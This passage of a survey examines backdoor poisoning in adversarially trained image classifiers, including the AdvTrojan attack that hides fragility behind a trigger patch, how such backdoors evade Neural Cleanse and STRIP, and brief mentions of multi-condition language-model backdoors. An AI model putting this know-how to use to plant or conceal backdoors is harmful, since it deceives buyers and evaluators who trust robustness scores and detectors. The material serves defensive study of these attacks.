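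One reviewer also called the scenario not very realistic, because poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 with correct labels means putting the sticker on half the pictures in the target class. The researchers confirmed the figure and pointed to their tests with fewer poisoned images. On ImageNet, half of one class is only 0.05% of the data. Another reviewer thought it unfair to speak of a false sense of security, since the designers of defences against adversarial examples had never promised to stop backdoors. This is a fair defence of the designers, but it does not help a buyer who takes a robustness score as a general sign of safety.

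One reviewer noted that the paper compared only networks with no robustness and networks with a lot of it. In reply, the researchers trained four CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The backdoor succeeded at least 99.3% of the time in all four, so the paper still had no example of a network where it only partly worked. The reviewer also suspected that testing with only five to ten PGD steps made the networks look more robust than they were. With 200 steps, accuracy under attack fell from 45% to 39% on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 92% on MNIST, so the original scores were somewhat too high, but the networks were still far more robust than ordinary ones.

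Another question was whether smaller input gradients would by themselves make a network more vulnerable to backdoors. The link to adversarial training comes from a first-order approximation, which holds for small budgets:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

The left side is the loss that adversarial training minimises. The right side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient, so penalising the gradient directly should have a similar effect. The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10:

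| Penalty strength | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 80.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.035 | 13.2% | 99.3% |

Backdoor success rises steadily, and this table includes some of the missing mid-range values. Most of the increase comes before the network gains any useful robustness, so the harm does not seem to depend on robustness.

The baselines are less reassuring because they vary widely. The backdoor success rate was 45.3% in the network with no penalty, 64.1% in the paper's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and 27.5% in another ordinary network trained with the settings of TRADES, a different adversarial-training method. TRADES itself raised this last figure to 98.8%. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size evidently varies a good deal with the details of training.

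The direction can change when the labels are wrong. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, applied a penalty on the squared input gradient to a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR images. The attacker had stamped an L-shaped trigger on 2% of the images and changed their labels to the target class. Here a stronger penalty made the backdoor less effective:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 passes | Backdoor success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Backdoor success, 450 passes |
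|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

Granziol explains this with kernel regression, a simpler type of model that mathematicians use to approximate very wide networks. If the trigger shifts the model's score by $\Delta f$, it also adds a term to the squared gradient:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x_0)\|^2 = R\,(\Delta f)^2$$

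Here $x_0$ is a triggered image, and $R$ depends on how closely that image resembles the poisoned training examples. The penalty grows with the square of the trigger's effect, so it is large for a trigger strong enough to override the rest of the image. A dirty-label trigger has to be that strong during training because the rest of the image indicates a different class from the label, whereas a clean-label trigger only has to support the class the image already shows. This difference may explain why the two experiments disagree, although they also used different networks and penalties.

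Longer training largely undid the protection in Granziol's table. At the strongest penalty, training five times longer gained about four points of accuracy but raised the backdoor's success rate from 6.63% to 70.68%. Granziol concludes that the penalty works by reducing the network's capacity to fit its training data, including the trigger. A developer who keeps training to regain the lost accuracy may also restore the backdoor.

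### Larger budgets and warped images

Gao and colleagues argued that Weng and colleagues had tested too narrow a form of adversarial training. They poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10, a tenth of the share Weng and colleagues had used, by adding a 3×3 checkerboard to correctly labelled images. Then they trained ResNet-18 networks against several kinds of perturbation.

With L∞ perturbations, the outcome depended on the budget. At 12/255 the backdoor still worked 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255 backdoor success was close to zero, but accuracy had fallen to about 70%. The earlier study's reply to its reviewers included a network trained at 16/255 whose backdoor succeeded 99.9% of the time, so Gao and colleagues are not quite right to call the earlier findings incomplete for ignoring the budget. The two groups used different networks and stickers, but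 the most obvious difference is the amount of poison. Gao and colleagues put the trigger on a twentieth of the target class, while the earlier study put it on half. A large budget can probably stop the network from learning a rare trigger but not a common one.

Spatial adversarial training was much more effective against the patch. It trains the network on images whose pixels have been moved slightly, rather than changed in value, with the distortion chosen to increase the loss as much as possible. Backdoor success fell from 100% to 3.03%, while accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the warping destroys the patch. A small shift leaves a bird recognizable but can scramble a checkerboard three pixels wide, which would leave the network no stable pattern to associate with the label.

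The search for the worst distortion matters, because random warping did less. At nearly the same accuracy, 83.68%, it left backdoor success at 44.98%.

Triggers that cover the whole picture gave the opposite results. For the faint overlay of a cartoon cat, spatial training reduced the attack's success rate only to about 80%, presumably because a slight warp leaves the cat recognizable. L∞ training with a budget of just 4/255 reduced it from 98.47% to 4.56%. Gao and colleagues blend in the cat at 10% opacity in the main CIFAR-10 tests of their later journal version. At that opacity, a black or white part of the overlay changes a mid-grey pixel by about 13 levels, compared with about 128 for an opaque patch. A perturbation of at most 4 levels cannot erase such a trigger, but it can disrupt a substantial part of it.

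A developer does not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two methods in composite adversarial training, which applies a small adversarial warp to each training image and then an L∞ attack with a budget of 2/255. They tested it on seven backdoors, using the stronger dirty-label attack for the patches. On CIFAR-10, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and none succeeded more than 5.48% of the time. Under four other defences, the average ranged from 7.77% to 79.00%. On CIFAR-100, composite adversarial training reduced the average to 5.46%, though one overlay still worked 22.88% of the time.

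The defence sharply reduced accuracy, from 94.41% to 81.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.89% to 56.18% on CIFAR-100. The journal version recovers one or two points by mixing a little random noise into the adversarial perturbation. It also reports that composite training weakens a patch backdoor but does not remove it when the attacker poisons 5% or 10% of the data, and that a trigger made of faint stripes partly survives even at lower poisoning rates.

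Gao and colleagues also tried an attack designed around the defence, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time against L∞ training at 8/255. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because the attack succeeded at most 48.68% of the time even against ordinary training. It optimised small changes to the poisoned images but never put the trigger in the training data. The plain checkerboard, which was not designed around the defence, succeeded 100% of the time against L∞ training at the larger budget of 12/255.

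### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, approached the problem through theory. They asked what a learning problem must be like for a backdoor to be possible at all. Their answer is a quantity called memorisation capacity. Take a correct classifier $h^*$ and a set of models $\mathcal{H}$ that training could produce. The memorisation capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate groups of inputs, $X_1, \ldots, X_k$, for which the following holds. Whatever labels $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ someone assigns to the groups, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a model $\hat h$ with

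$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. Such a model is always right on ordinary data and also obeys arbitrary rules about inputs that never occur there. Manoj and Blum proved that, for classifiers with two classes, a dirty-label backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity is at least 1 when the groups are images with an allowed trigger. If it is zero, no such attack can succeed.

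In a small example based on their treatment of linear classifiers, each input has three numbers, and the third is always 0 in ordinary data. The classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ and answers "yes" if it is positive. Because $w_3$ has no effect on ordinary inputs, an attacker can set it to any value. If the trigger sets $x_3$ to $\eta$ and $w_3\eta$ is larger than the magnitude of any ordinary score, every triggered input gets a "yes".

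Now suppose the developer trains against changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in the third number. Let the ordinary scores lie between $m$ and $M$ in size. The classifier stays correct under this attack only if $w_3\varepsilon < m$, and the trigger works on every input only if $w_3\eta > M$. Both can hold whenever

$$\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon} > \frac{M}{m}$$

With scores between 1 and 3, a perturbation budget of 0.3 and a trigger of size 1, any $w_3$ between 3 and 3.33 gives a classifier that is perfectly robust and has a perfect backdoor. If the trigger is also limited to 0.3, $w_3$ would have to be both above 10 and below 3.33, which is impossible. Adversarial training removes the spare capacity that a backdoor needs if its trigger fits within the budget, but leaves capacity for backdoors with larger triggers.

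Manoj and Blum also proved that, under certain conditions, adversarial training either produces a classifier that resists the backdoor or reveals that someone has tampered with the training set. The developer must know the full set of possible triggers, have enough data, and be able to minimise the worst-case loss over all those triggers. These conditions may not hold for neural networks, so Manoj and Blum ran an experiment on MNIST. The trigger was a faint X in the top-left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3. They added mislabelled digits with this X so that these made up 5% to 30% of the training set, then trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3.

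The backdoor worked every time with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it succeeded at most 5% of the time when the target class was 0. The highest success rate across all ten target classes was 6%, with 30% of the data poisoned.

When 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the training set was poisoned, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% of the training examples, respectively. These error rates exceed the poisoned share by only two or three points, so the network evidently learned almost none of the false labels. The loss under attack also rose, from 9% of training examples in a clean dataset to 13% with 5% poisoned and 41% with 30% poisoned. A developer who knows what to expect from clean data could take this rise as a warning, although the difference at 5% is small. Clean-label poisoning probably wouldn't produce the same warning, because the poisoned images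 match their labels and the sticker makes them easier to classify.

### Reconciling the results

The experiments differ in their triggers, labels and budgets, as well as in the network and the share of poisoned data.

| Experiment | Labels | Trigger | Training | Backdoor success, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | clean | 3×3 sticker | L∞, 0.3 | 17.2% → 67.2% |
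| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | dirty | X, at most 0.3 | L∞, 0.3 | 100% → 0–6% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | clean | 3×3 sticker | L∞, 8/255 | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | clean | 3×3 checkerboard | L∞, 12/255 | 100% → 100% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | clean | 3×3 checkerboard | L∞, 16/255 | 100% → about 0% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | clean | 3×3 checkerboard | spatial | 100% → 3.03% |
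| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | dirty | faint overlay | L∞, 4/255 | 98.47% → 4.56% |

The two MNIST experiments are the most useful comparison because both used PGD training at 0.3 but reached opposite conclusions. The difference may come from the labels. If PGD erases the X trigger from a 3 mislabelled as 0, the result is an ordinary 3 whose label conflicts with those of thousands of correctly labelled 3s. Erasing a trigger from a correctly labelled digit creates no such conflict.

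But false labels alone do not let adversarial training remove a backdoor. When a reviewer asked about dirty-label attacks, Weng and colleagues answered that these succeeded about equally often with ordinary and adversarial training. The more important difference seems to be that the X fits inside the budget and the sticker does not. PGD can remove the X from a poisoned digit, and it can also add the X to a clean one, which trains the network to ignore it. It can do neither with a sticker that changes pixels by more than 0.3. Varying labels and trigger strength separately in one experiment would settle the matter, but nobody has done so.

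Adversarial training may not always remove a backdoor whose trigger fits within the perturbation budget, because the attack used in training also has to find the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) ran PGD on networks with known backdoors and, as in adversarial training, counted any wrong answer as a success. PGD caused many errors, but they did not favor the backdoor's target class. For most images, the inputs that activate the backdoor were not nearby. When PGD can raise the loss more easily in other directions, training against it may leave the backdoor untouched.

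Other recent work has not resolved the dispute. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reprints Manoj and Blum's MNIST results, so it is not a replication. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied suppliers who control both the data and the training. Their trigger is a faint perturbation of the whole image, the type that L∞ training removed in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This backdoor held up better than twelve earlier ones against nine methods of repairing a trained network. One of the nine, I-BAU, resembles adversarial training because it looks for perturbations that mislead the network while fine-tuning it to stay accurate on clean data. But a repair made after training cannot show whether adversarial training from the start would have kept the backdoor out.

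### When adversarial training removes a trigger

Adversarial training has removed backdoors when the perturbations used in training could erase, distort or imitate the trigger. L∞ training works against faint changes to the whole image and spatial training works against small patches, but neither is reliable against both. The poisoned share of the training data also has to be small, and how small depends on the method. The developer has to apply the defence while the network is learning from the poisoned data. The defence also lowers accuracy, in these experiments often by ten points or more. If the perturbations cannot affect the trigger, adversarial training may make a clean-label attack succeed when it would otherwise have failed. It may also change how well backdoor detectors work on the finished network.

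A buyer of a finished model controls none of these conditions. The supplier chose the training data, perturbation type and budget, and the buyer usually cannot find out what triggers the data contained. A high robustness score does not show that the supplier chose well. Leaderboards favor L∞ training at 8/255, and that training left the sticker's success rate at 99.9%. Composite training used a quarter of that budget, and its warping step covers changes that leaderboards do not test. Even a buyer who knows how an honest supplier trained the network would have to guess what the attacker's trigger looks like, and a dishonest supplier can choose the trigger after deciding how to train.

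## AdvTrojan: a network that is robust until the trigger appears

A dishonest supplier can also make a network's robustness depend on the trigger. Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, built image classifiers that resist small perturbations in ordinary tests but lose this resistance when the picture contains a particular white patch. They designed this attack, AdvTrojan, so that people who test the network for robustness will trust it.

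Two years earlier, in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) had optimised adversarial inputs and poisoned models together and found that each made the other more effective. Liu and colleagues point out that this attack makes the network easier to fool with a perturbation, so a robustness test could expose the weakness. With AdvTrojan, the weakness appears only when the trigger is present.

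### The switch

Unlike an ordinary backdoor trigger, which causes the wrong answer by itself, AdvTrojan's trigger should have no effect on the answer unless the attacker also adds an adversarial perturbation.

| Input | Ordinary backdoored network | AdvTrojan network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | correct | correct |
| Perturbation alone | wrong | correct |
| Trigger alone | target class | correct |
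| Trigger and perturbation | wrong | wrong |

These are the intended answers. In practice even a good robust network misclassifies many perturbed images.

Liu and colleagues define the behaviour with a switching function:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{ordinary}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ f_{\text{robust}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_{\text{robust}}$ is a network with adversarial training and $f_{\text{ordinary}}$ is one without it. For a standard backdoor, the first line would be the target class for every image. In AdvTrojan both lines are accurate classifiers, so a dog with the patch is still classified as "dog". But $f_{\text{ordinary}}$ is fragile, so when the patch is present, a perturbation that $f_{\text{robust}}$ would have withstood changes the prediction.

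Liu and colleagues call this "fake robustness", which is a slightly misleading name because the network's resistance seems to be real when the trigger is absent. A collapsed network, by contrast, only appears resistant until it is tested with a stronger attack. The resistance of an AdvTrojan network does not extend to images with the trigger.

### How a patch could turn robustness off

Like Weng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues distinguish stable features, which adversarial training favours, from fragile ones. They propose that an AdvTrojan network contains both kinds, and that the trigger determines whether the fragile ones affect its output.

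In their model, the network first detects simple patterns and then combines them into higher-level features. One of the simple signals, $p_k$, is 1 when the patch is absent and 0 when it is present. A simplified version of their equation for a fragile feature $q$ is

$$q = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i w_i p_i - c\,p_k\Big)$$

where the $p_i$ are the other simple patterns, the $w_i$ are their weights, and $c$ is a large number. Suppose the weighted patterns add up to 2 and $c$ is 10. Without the patch, $q = \max(0, 2 - 10) = 0$, so the fragile feature has no influence on the answer. With the patch, $q = \max(0, 2 - 0) = 2$, and the feature counts. Stable features have no $p_k$ term, so they work the same way in both cases. On an unperturbed image, the fragile and stable features usually agree about the label, which is why the patch alone does not change the answer.

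To look for such a shift, Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary network, a PGD-trained one and an AdvTrojan one. They added the patch to 128 random test images at strengths from 0 to 100% and recorded the features each network computed after its convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. They then measured the cosine distance between the features with and without the patch. The distance stayed small at every strength in the ordinary and PGD-trained networks. In the AdvTrojan network, it rose markedly at 60% strength on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and sharply above 80% on CIFAR-10. The patch also strengthened a small group of features in the AdvTrojan network, while the changes in the other two were spread almost evenly.

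This shows that the patch changes how the AdvTrojan network represents an image, but not that the strengthened features are the fragile ones. Liu and colleagues infer that from the network's failure under attack. They trained the network to imitate an ordinary classifier whenever the patch was present, so almost any mechanism would probably produce a large shift in representation. A more direct test would perturb the images and check whether the strengthened features change most.

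### Comparison with a PGD-trained network

In all three datasets, Liu and colleagues found the test accuracies of the AdvTrojan and PGD-trained networks "indistinguishable", both on clean images and under PGD. They plot the PGD-trained network's scores without printing the figures, but they do print those of the AdvTrojan network:

| Images given to the AdvTrojan network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
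|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| PGD, without the working trigger | 90.79% | 69.80% | 39.82% |
| Trigger and PGD | 1.27% | 2.49% | 0.27% |
| Trigger and PGD computed on another network | 10.76% | 7.73% | 1.37% |

The L∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table has no row for the trigger alone because Liu and colleagues report only that it did not change accuracy.

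The second row is somewhat ambiguous. Liu and colleagues say in one place that these images contain only a perturbation, and in another that they also have the trigger at a random location. If the second description is right, the row is a useful control because it shows that a white patch in the wrong place does not turn off the robustness. But they also write that the attack is "not sensitive" to the trigger's location. Both can be true if the attacker can choose any location before training but must use the same one afterwards.

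The CIFAR-10 network would look like a mediocre robust model. With the same budget and number of PGD steps, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 50.0%, about ten points higher, though its clean accuracy was two points lower. Liu and colleagues argue that masked gradients do not explain their network's score, because its accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows. This is weak evidence, since they stopped at 8/255 instead of continuing until accuracy reached zero. A better sign is that accuracy levelled off as they increased PGD to 1,000 steps. They do not report testing with AutoAttack or any other attack that works without gradients, so the true robust accuracy could be lower.

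Once the trigger is present, even a weak attack works. PGD with two or more steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, and single-step FGSM also reduced it substantially.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate close to 100% in most experiments, but this counts any wrong answer as a success. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could choose the answer. The network gave the attacker's chosen answer 32% of the time on MNIST, 26% on Fashion-MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten possible target classes. On MNIST, the rate was 71.79% when the target was 8 but only 9.62% when it was 0. An ordinary dirty-label backdoor often comes close to 100% on this measure, so AdvTrojan gives the attacker less control, though it is harder to find.

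### Tests of the defences

Liu and colleagues tried three existing backdoor detectors. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can send many images to. STRIP examines inputs while the model is in use. It overlays other pictures on each input and raises an alarm if the answer hardly changes, since a strong trigger would keep forcing the same class. Ensemble STRIP, which Pang and colleagues proposed against combined attacks, first reconstructs a trigger with Neural Cleanse and adds it to images before applying STRIP. The table gives the share of images with both trigger and perturbation that each detector missed:

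| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 83.77% | 87.84% | 100% |
| STRIP | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| Ensemble STRIP | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both versions of STRIP were set to raise false alarms on 2% of clean images. At this setting, STRIP's designers had reported that it missed 1.1% of images with ordinary backdoor triggers on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. Even when allowed up to 10% false alarms, STRIP still missed more than 30% of the AdvTrojan images. This is probably because an overlay disrupts the perturbation, which the attacker computed for one particular image, and the patch alone cannot keep the model's prediction the same.

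The Neural Cleanse result is less clear than its miss rates suggest. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the ten classes on MNIST, one on Fashion-MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, so a buyer who rejects any network with a flagged class would have rejected two of the three. We can't tell whether that would have been luck, because Liu and colleagues do not report how often the tool flags a class in their clean networks.

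They also do not test an adversarially trained network with an ordinary backdoor, so the failure may have little to do with AdvTrojan's design. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) ran Neural Cleanse on adversarially trained networks, half of them with ordinary backdoors. When each backdoor had a single target class, Neural Cleanse correctly classified the networks as backdoored or clean 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

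Liu and colleagues also built Adaptive Neural Cleanse, a defence specifically against AdvTrojan. For each class, it looks for a small pattern that leaves the model's answer correct by itself but lets a perturbation push images into that class. No class stood out in any of the runs they describe. They attribute this to the difficulty of searching over both patterns and perturbations.

Neural Cleanse may miss AdvTrojan for a simpler reason. It flags a class when its pattern is much smaller than the others', because an ordinary backdoor favours one target. AdvTrojan's patch makes the network fragile in general, and the attacker can then push images towards various classes. Even if the search found the patch every time, it might find it for most classes, and none would look unusual. The attack's designers also built this defence, and they had less reason than a defender would to keep improving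 it.

The certified robustness test is the least informative. Liu and colleagues applied a form of randomized smoothing, with 100 noisy copies per image, to images that already contained the trigger and perturbation. They counted only images whose guarantee extended beyond an L2 distance of 0.4. Accuracy on these was 0% for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.39% for CIFAR-10.

But this guarantee only means that the answer stays the same near the image the network received. If that image is already an attack, the guarantee protects the wrong answer. The perturbation alone can also be larger than the guarantee covers. If it moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 levels, its L2 size is

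$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

so a radius of 0.4 may not reach back to the unperturbed image, and the patch adds further distance. A clean network would probably also do badly in such a test. It would have been more useful to compute guarantees for images with only the trigger and see whether they shrank compared with those for clean images.

### What the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues write that an attacker could plant the backdoor by modifying a public model and sharing it again, by working on the team that trains the model, or just by poisoning the training data. Their poisoned data is unusual, however, because it makes up 10–20% of the training set and pairs each image with another network's full output scores. Public image collections normally give each image a single label.

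An honest developer's adversarial training would also attack the images that contain the trigger, which might teach the network to resist perturbations when the patch is present. Liu and colleagues' training procedure does not do this. Their experiments are therefore good evidence about a dishonest supplier, but provide little evidence about someone who can only add pictures to a public dataset.

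Liu and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server without sharing their data. One attacker joined ten honest participants. On CIFAR-10, the shared model classified about 65% of images correctly, with or without the trigger, and over 40% of perturbed images. When images had both the trigger and a perturbation, its accuracy was only about 12%. Krum, a method of combining updates meant to resist malicious participants, did not prevent this. So the attacker may not need to control the whole training process, though the shared model was much less accurate than the one Liu and colleagues trained themselves.

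When the model is in use, the attacker has to add the patch and compute a perturbation for each image, but can do this without querying the deployed model. Liu and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separately trained ordinary network, and these still caused errors on at least 89% of the images (last row of the accuracy table). However, the attacker must be able to alter the image file or the data that reaches the model. Gu and colleagues' yellow Post-it note worked on a real stop sign, whereas all of AdvTrojan's tests used digital images.

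Most of the evidence also comes from small images. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images are 28×28 pixels, and the network Liu and colleagues used for them, LeNet, dates from 1998. Their one test on larger images used Caltech-101, whose photographs are about 300×200 pixels. Accuracy was 40.73% on clean images, 12.30% on perturbed images and 0% on perturbed images that also contained the trigger. Few buyers would accept accuracy this low, so the test does not show that AdvTrojan can pass for a good robust model on larger images.

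### Later detectors and other conditional backdoors

Detectors have improved since 2021, but the newer results do not show whether they would detect AdvTrojan. Mirzaei and colleagues' scanner, TRODO, perturbs images from outside the network's classes and measures how much the network's confidence rises. On the adversarially trained networks where Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing, TRODO was right 87.3% of the time. The eight attacks in that test all used triggers that work without an added perturbation. TRODO might detect other traces of AdvTrojan's training, but its signal could be weak because the network is supposed to behave like a clean robust one when the patch is absent.

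Recent evidence suggests that triggers with little effect on their own are still hard for Neural Cleanse to detect. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors designed to have a lower attack success rate. Neural Cleanse identified the target class of the original, reliable backdoor, but could not tell the weakened versions from clean networks. AdvTrojan's trigger is an extreme case because it is not meant to change any answers on its own.

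Even finding and removing one trigger may not be enough. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested defences that reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, and found other patterns that still activated the backdoor more than 90% of the time. Those networks had ordinary backdoors with a target class, which the search used to find these patterns. It is unknown whether several different patches could turn off an AdvTrojan network's robustness.

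Other researchers have built backdoors that need more than one condition. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) demonstrates a language model that misbehaves only when a prompt starts with a certain token and also exceeds a certain length. Training had to ensure that the model learned both conditions, because the token tended to dominate. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes language-model backdoors that activate only when several keys, spread over different parts of the prompt, are all present. For image classifiers, *Capacity Overflow* (2026) mentions backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the picture, and adds one that depends on how many inputs the system processes at once. Testing each condition separately would miss all of these backdoors. AdvTrojan's second condition, by contrast, is an attack computed for the particular image, so a tester has to run an attack as well as guess the trigger.

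### Testing the combination

An evaluator who runs PGD on ordinary CIFAR-10 images would measure a robust accuracy of about 40% for the AdvTrojan network. A second evaluator who puts the trigger patch on unperturbed images would still measure a normal clean accuracy of about 89%. Accuracy falls to 0.27% when the patch and PGD are used together, which neither evaluator would expect from these results.

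A combined test would add a possible trigger to the images, run the attack on them, and measure how far robust accuracy falls. Each trial takes little compute because a few PGD steps are enough once the right patch is present, but there are many patches to try. A 3×3 patch can go in 30 × 30 = 900 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and if each of its nine pixels is either black or white, there are 512 patterns for each position. That makes 460,800 patches before allowing for colours or other sizes.

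A gradient-based search could try far fewer candidate patterns. It should look for one pattern that lowers robust accuracy across all classes, since AdvTrojan need not favour a single target. The evaluator should also compare the network with robust networks from other sources, because a patch can make even a clean network easier to fool by hiding part of the object.

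## Searching for backdoors in adversarially trained networks

An evaluator who does not know a backdoor's trigger can try to reconstruct it from the network. This method, called trigger inversion, often recovers small patch triggers from ordinary networks. It has mostly failed to identify which adversarially trained networks contain a backdoor, though it has helped researchers remove backdoors they had planted themselves.

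### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known form of trigger inversion. It treats each class in turn as the attacker's possible target and looks for a single patch that sends most images to that class. For class $k$, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot t,\;k\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ and pattern $t$ have the same roles as in the formula for stamping a patch on an image, except that mask values can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the network classifies the patched images as $k$. The second term sums the mask's values to penalise large patches, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The search needs the network's weights and some clean images, but no poisoned data.

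Some patch will work for every class, since a picture of a frog that covers most of the image will naturally produce the answer "frog". Neural Cleanse therefore compares sizes. A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to the target class, so the patch for that class should be unusually small. If $s_k$ is the size of the mask for class $k$, its anomaly index is

$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

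where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose the median patch covers 60 pixels and the MAD is 4. A class with a 12-pixel patch has an index of 48 / 5.93 ≈ 8.1, far above the usual threshold of 2. That threshold is not very strict. If the patch sizes in a clean ten-class network followed a normal distribution, at least one class would look suspiciously small about a fifth of the time.

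### Why inversion struggles with robust networks

Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models*, planted backdoors in networks that they trained with PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and changed the label of every poisoned image to class 7. The visible triggers were one or two small squares covering less than 1% of the picture, and the invisible ones were faint patterns over the whole picture. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

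| Trigger | Data poisoned | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | – | 68.64% |
| One square | 1% | 99.14% | 82.58% | 68.26% |
| Two squares | 1% | 99.97% | 99.85% | 68.17% |
| Faint fixed pattern | 30% | 99.02% | 21.08% | 61.10% |
| Faint optimised pattern | 30% | 53.02% | 22.72% | 61.37% |

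A buyer could not use robust accuracy to tell the networks with visible triggers from the clean one, because the scores differ by less than half a point. Across all three datasets, visible triggers succeeded 96.4% of the time in robust networks and faint ones 39.3%, averaging 67.8% overall. These figures slightly overstate the attack's success because Soremekun and colleagues included test images that already belonged to class 7. Even a clean network would score about 10% on this measure, so the two faint backdoors in the robust CIFAR-10 networks barely worked.

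They then ran Neural Cleanse on two CIFAR-10 networks with the one-square trigger. It identified class 7 in the ordinary network but missed it in all 14 runs on the robust network, across various search limits and step sizes. The index for class 7 never exceeded 1.83 in those runs. It was the highest of the ten classes in the two runs with the smallest search limits, so the backdoor may have left a trace too weak to reach the threshold.

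This result comes from one robust network with one trigger. The search also seems to differ from the original Neural Cleanse. Soremekun and colleagues ran PGD within a fixed limit and measured how far the images moved, instead of shrinking a mask. The result is more believable because Mirzaei and colleagues tested many adversarially trained networks and found that Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing.

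An experiment in *AEGIS* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, suggests a reason. Soremekun and colleagues took ten random CIFAR-10 images, blanked out a 12×12 square in each, and filled it with whatever made the network most confident that the image showed a frog, which was not the backdoor's target. They pasted these squares onto 100 other images. The most effective square made the robust network classify 84% of them as frogs, while the ordinary network classified none as frogs.

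Adversarial training makes a network rely on larger, more stable features, so a square of frog-like texture can make it predict "frog" on many different pictures. In the ordinary network, the optimised square probably depended on details of the picture around it. If every class of a robust network has an effective patch like this, the attacker's patch may no longer stand out from the others.

However, the frog square covers 144 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, or about 14%, which makes it much bigger than the planted trigger. Neural Cleanse compares patch sizes, so a large patch for "frog" would not by itself hide a tiny one for class 7. The experiment shows that classes the attacker didn't target have effective patches in a robust network, but not that these patches are as small as the attacker's.

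### Looking for an extra cluster

Soremekun and colleagues designed their own detector, AEGIS, for adversarially trained networks. Instead of comparing patch sizes, it checks whether the network has learned more than one kind of picture for the same class. Suppose an attacker stamps a square on assorted clothes and labels them "sneaker". The training set then contains two kinds of "sneakers", and a robust network should learn both. AEGIS examines each class in four steps:

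1. It takes 500 random training images of any class and changes them with gradient steps to make the network as confident as possible that they show a sneaker.
2. It records the output of the network's last hidden layer for these generated images and for real training images of sneakers.
3. It reduces the outputs to a simple map with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar items close together.
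4. It counts the clusters on the map with an algorithm called mean shift, which looks for places where the points are dense.

A clean class should have two clusters, one for the real images and one for the generated images, which exaggerate the class's features. A third cluster suggests a backdoor. In the poisoned sneaker class, some generated images looked like sneakers and others contained the attacker's square. An evaluator can check the algorithm's result by looking at the images in a suspicious cluster.

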